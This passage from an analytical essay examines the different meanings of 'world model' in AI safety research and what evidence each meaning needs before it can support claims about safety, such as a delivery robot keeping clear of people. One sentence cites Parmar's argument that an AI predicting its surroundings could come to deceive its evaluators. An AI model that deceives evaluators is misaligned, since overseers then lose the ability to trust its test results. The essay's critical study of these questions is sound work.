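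A conformal tube also differs from a sound abstraction, which must allow for everything the real system can do. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) explains that a conformal set contains a future run with a given probability, but may differ greatly from the full set of states the system can reach. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025), which uses a related method, states that guaranteeing zero failures would require complete knowledge of how the environment behaves.

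A proof can use a learned predictor as a premise if there is a justified bound on the predictor's error. The conclusion will usually be probabilistic, and it will apply only to a specific policy, range of conditions and number of steps.

#### A programme for verifiable world models

In a February 2026 paper, Delgrange proposes keeping such guarantees up to date while an agent learns. The agent's reward would come directly from a formal specification. A verifier would check the policy during training and could reject risky updates. The agent would keep re-estimating its model's error, and the verifier would mark places like the shortcut as uncertified until there was enough data about them.

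When the agent meets something new, a language model would write a new world model as a program. If a corridor is blocked, for example, the language model would revise the specification and describe the new layout in a formal language, and a checking program would look for inconsistencies. A person could read this program, so it is more like the environment assumptions in a safety proof than like a trained network, but the checking program could not check whether the description matched the building.

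The paper appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas and reports no experiments. Delgrange acknowledges that current error estimates are conservative and often assume the data do not change or the agent has already explored everywhere. The generated programs may also be inconsistent, and repeated verification may be too slow. Because the bounds from 2023 were loose, better error estimates seem to be the most urgent part of the programme.

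### "The proof holds in the model, so the robot is safe"

This inference needs the coverage premise, and learned models of cameras show how hard that can be to establish.

Two research groups use "world model" for a network that generates the image a camera would see in a given state. Written equations describe how the vehicle moves, so the network does not predict what happens next. To check a controller that steers by camera, a verifier starts with a range of positions and speeds. It computes every image the network could generate for them, every action the controller could take in response, and every position the vehicle could then reach.

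Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, train a network to generate one image per state. The network sacrifices accuracy in the background to be more accurate in the parts of the image that affect the controller's actions. This makes sense for a fixed controller, but a retrained controller might respond to other parts. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, add inputs for physical conditions such as lighting, each with a stated range. A proof then covers every combination of conditions within those ranges, but it covers a smear on the lens only if smears are one of the inputs.

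The missing premise is a limit on how far the real robot can stray from the modelled one. Suppose a proof shows that the modelled delivery robot always stops at least 40 centimetres from a person. If engineers can show that the real robot never stops more than 25 centimetres from the modelled stopping point, it still stops at least 15 centimetres from the person. If the difference can reach 50 centimetres, the proof doesn't rule out a collision.

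Geng and colleagues measured this difference from 20 starting points in each of four tasks. The average difference was less than 1% of the range of possible values in three tasks and 4.45% in the fourth, braking. An average over 20 starts doesn't limit how large the difference could be from other starts, and they leave establishing a statistical limit to future work. The "real" camera in these tests was also simulated, so a manufacturer would still have to address any difference between the simulated camera and a physical one.

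### Do published claims rely on the ambiguity?

Some published statements go beyond the evidence for them. Others are only loosely worded, and a hurried reader may misunderstand them even though the surrounding text makes their meaning clear. The six examples discussed here include both kinds, and were chosen because they connect world models or learned dynamics with safety.

Akinwande and colleagues report in their abstract that their procedure "resolves over 80% of the state space with a world model surrogate". The task is emergency braking, and "resolving" a case means either proving it safe or finding a failure. Of 10,000 combinations of distance and speed, the procedure proved 4,677 (fewer than half) safe, found a failure in 3,498 and left 1,825 undecided.

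Many of the failures are unavoidable. With the benchmark's strongest braking, a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs about 57 metres to stop, and nearly a third of the starts leave too little room for any controller to succeed. The claim is accurate, and the paper states that the images came from a simulator, that the vision network was simpler than the benchmark's own, and that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces". Someone who reads only the abstract might still think the paper describes a verified model of traffic.

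Geng and colleagues are more careful. They state in their abstract that the guarantee is for the "surrogate closed loop", and they repeat in their closing section that the certificates do not apply to the real system.

Ma and colleagues write that their method "provides sound probabilistic safety guarantees". This overstates the result, because their theorem assumes coverage from every starting situation and the method supplies it only on average. Correcting for this changes their best possible figure very little. They call their predictor a dynamics model, so the overstatement does not come from the phrase "world model".

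According to Delgrange's abstract, the proposed components would let agents "maintain correctness while adapting to novelty". The paper also cites earlier work, including the 2023 method, as showing that world models can be learned "with measurable abstraction error". That is true, but a measurable error can still be far too large for a useful guarantee. The problem is loose wording, since the paper calls itself a vision and lists its open problems.

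Waymo's claim that tests in its learned simulator create "a more rigorous safety benchmark" may well be true, but the announcement included no figures by which to judge it.

The clearest example of ambiguity comes from the press, in a Quanta Magazine article that reported that Yann LeCun, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Yoshua Bengio all consider world models essential for AI that is "truly smart, scientific and safe". LeCun means a learned predictor for planning, while Bengio means a set of theories with probabilities. According to the article, Google DeepMind is betting that a world model will form inside a network that trains on enough varied data. Evidence that one of these approaches is safe would not show that the others are. The article does warn readers that "no one can agree on the details".

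Parmar's step from predicting surroundings to deceiving evaluators comes closest to depending on a change in the meaning of "world model", though Parmar qualifies that step.

Six statements and one argument are too few to judge a whole literature. But in these cases, the only proven overstatement is unrelated to the phrase "world model", and most authors who use the phrase loosely also state the qualification. Someone who reads a summary, such as a hospital manager with a sales brochure, is more likely to be misled.

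### What the meanings have in common

One could object that this overstates the differences between the meanings. Zidan and colleagues think "world model" has broadened but kept its core idea, a learned representation of how an environment changes, which supports prediction and decisions. Chu and colleagues similarly treat the ability to predict the next state from a state and an action as central. The Shanghai team sees the split between models for understanding and models for prediction as a disagreement about which ability comes first, since the best systems will need both.

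On this view, a world model is anything that can be used to answer "what if" questions. The idea goes back to Craik, and it explains why the manufacturer can repair some of the inferences. A conformal tube can stand in for a list of possible events because a predictor and a proof's assumptions both describe what could happen. The theorems about capable agents work for a similar reason. An agent's choices depend on what would happen next, so an outsider can recover transition probabilities from them.

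The shared core doesn't cover every use. A network that represents only whether the corridor is occupied now cannot predict what would happen if the robot went in. The camera models instead predict what the robot would see if the corridor were in a certain state.

Two models can also answer the same question, one much more reliably than the other. A planner can benefit from answers that are usually right, while a proof requires a measure of how often they are wrong and by how much. The common core helps the officer see which evidence could be combined, but she or he still has to ask for the missing measurements.

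The table pairs each meaning with the evidence the officer should ask for and the most that this evidence can support.

| Meaning of "world model" | What the officer checks | Evidence needed | Claim it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment assumptions | The written list of doors, speeds and sensor faults | A checked proof, and measurements in this building for each assumption | The robot keeps the rule with the stated probability while the assumptions hold |
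| Learned predictor | The predictor together with the policy that uses it | Errors on runs made with the finished policy, including runs that test different actions in the same situation | Predictions stay within a stated margin, with a stated probability, for that policy, those conditions and that number of steps |
| Internal state representation | The network's activity when the corridor is occupied and when it is empty | Missed people and false alarms, judged by independent labels, and interventions that change the robot's choice | The network represents occupancy in the tested conditions, and the robot's choice depends on it |
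| Model implied by behaviour | The robot's choices under many goals and after changes to the building | Success at long sequences of goals, with separate results for goals that involve people | An outsider can estimate how the environment behaves from the robot's choices, within a calculated error |
| A component that can fail or be attacked | The model and everything that relies on it | Comparisons with real outcomes, and attacks by testers who know the defences | Failures stay below a stated rate under the tested conditions and attacks |
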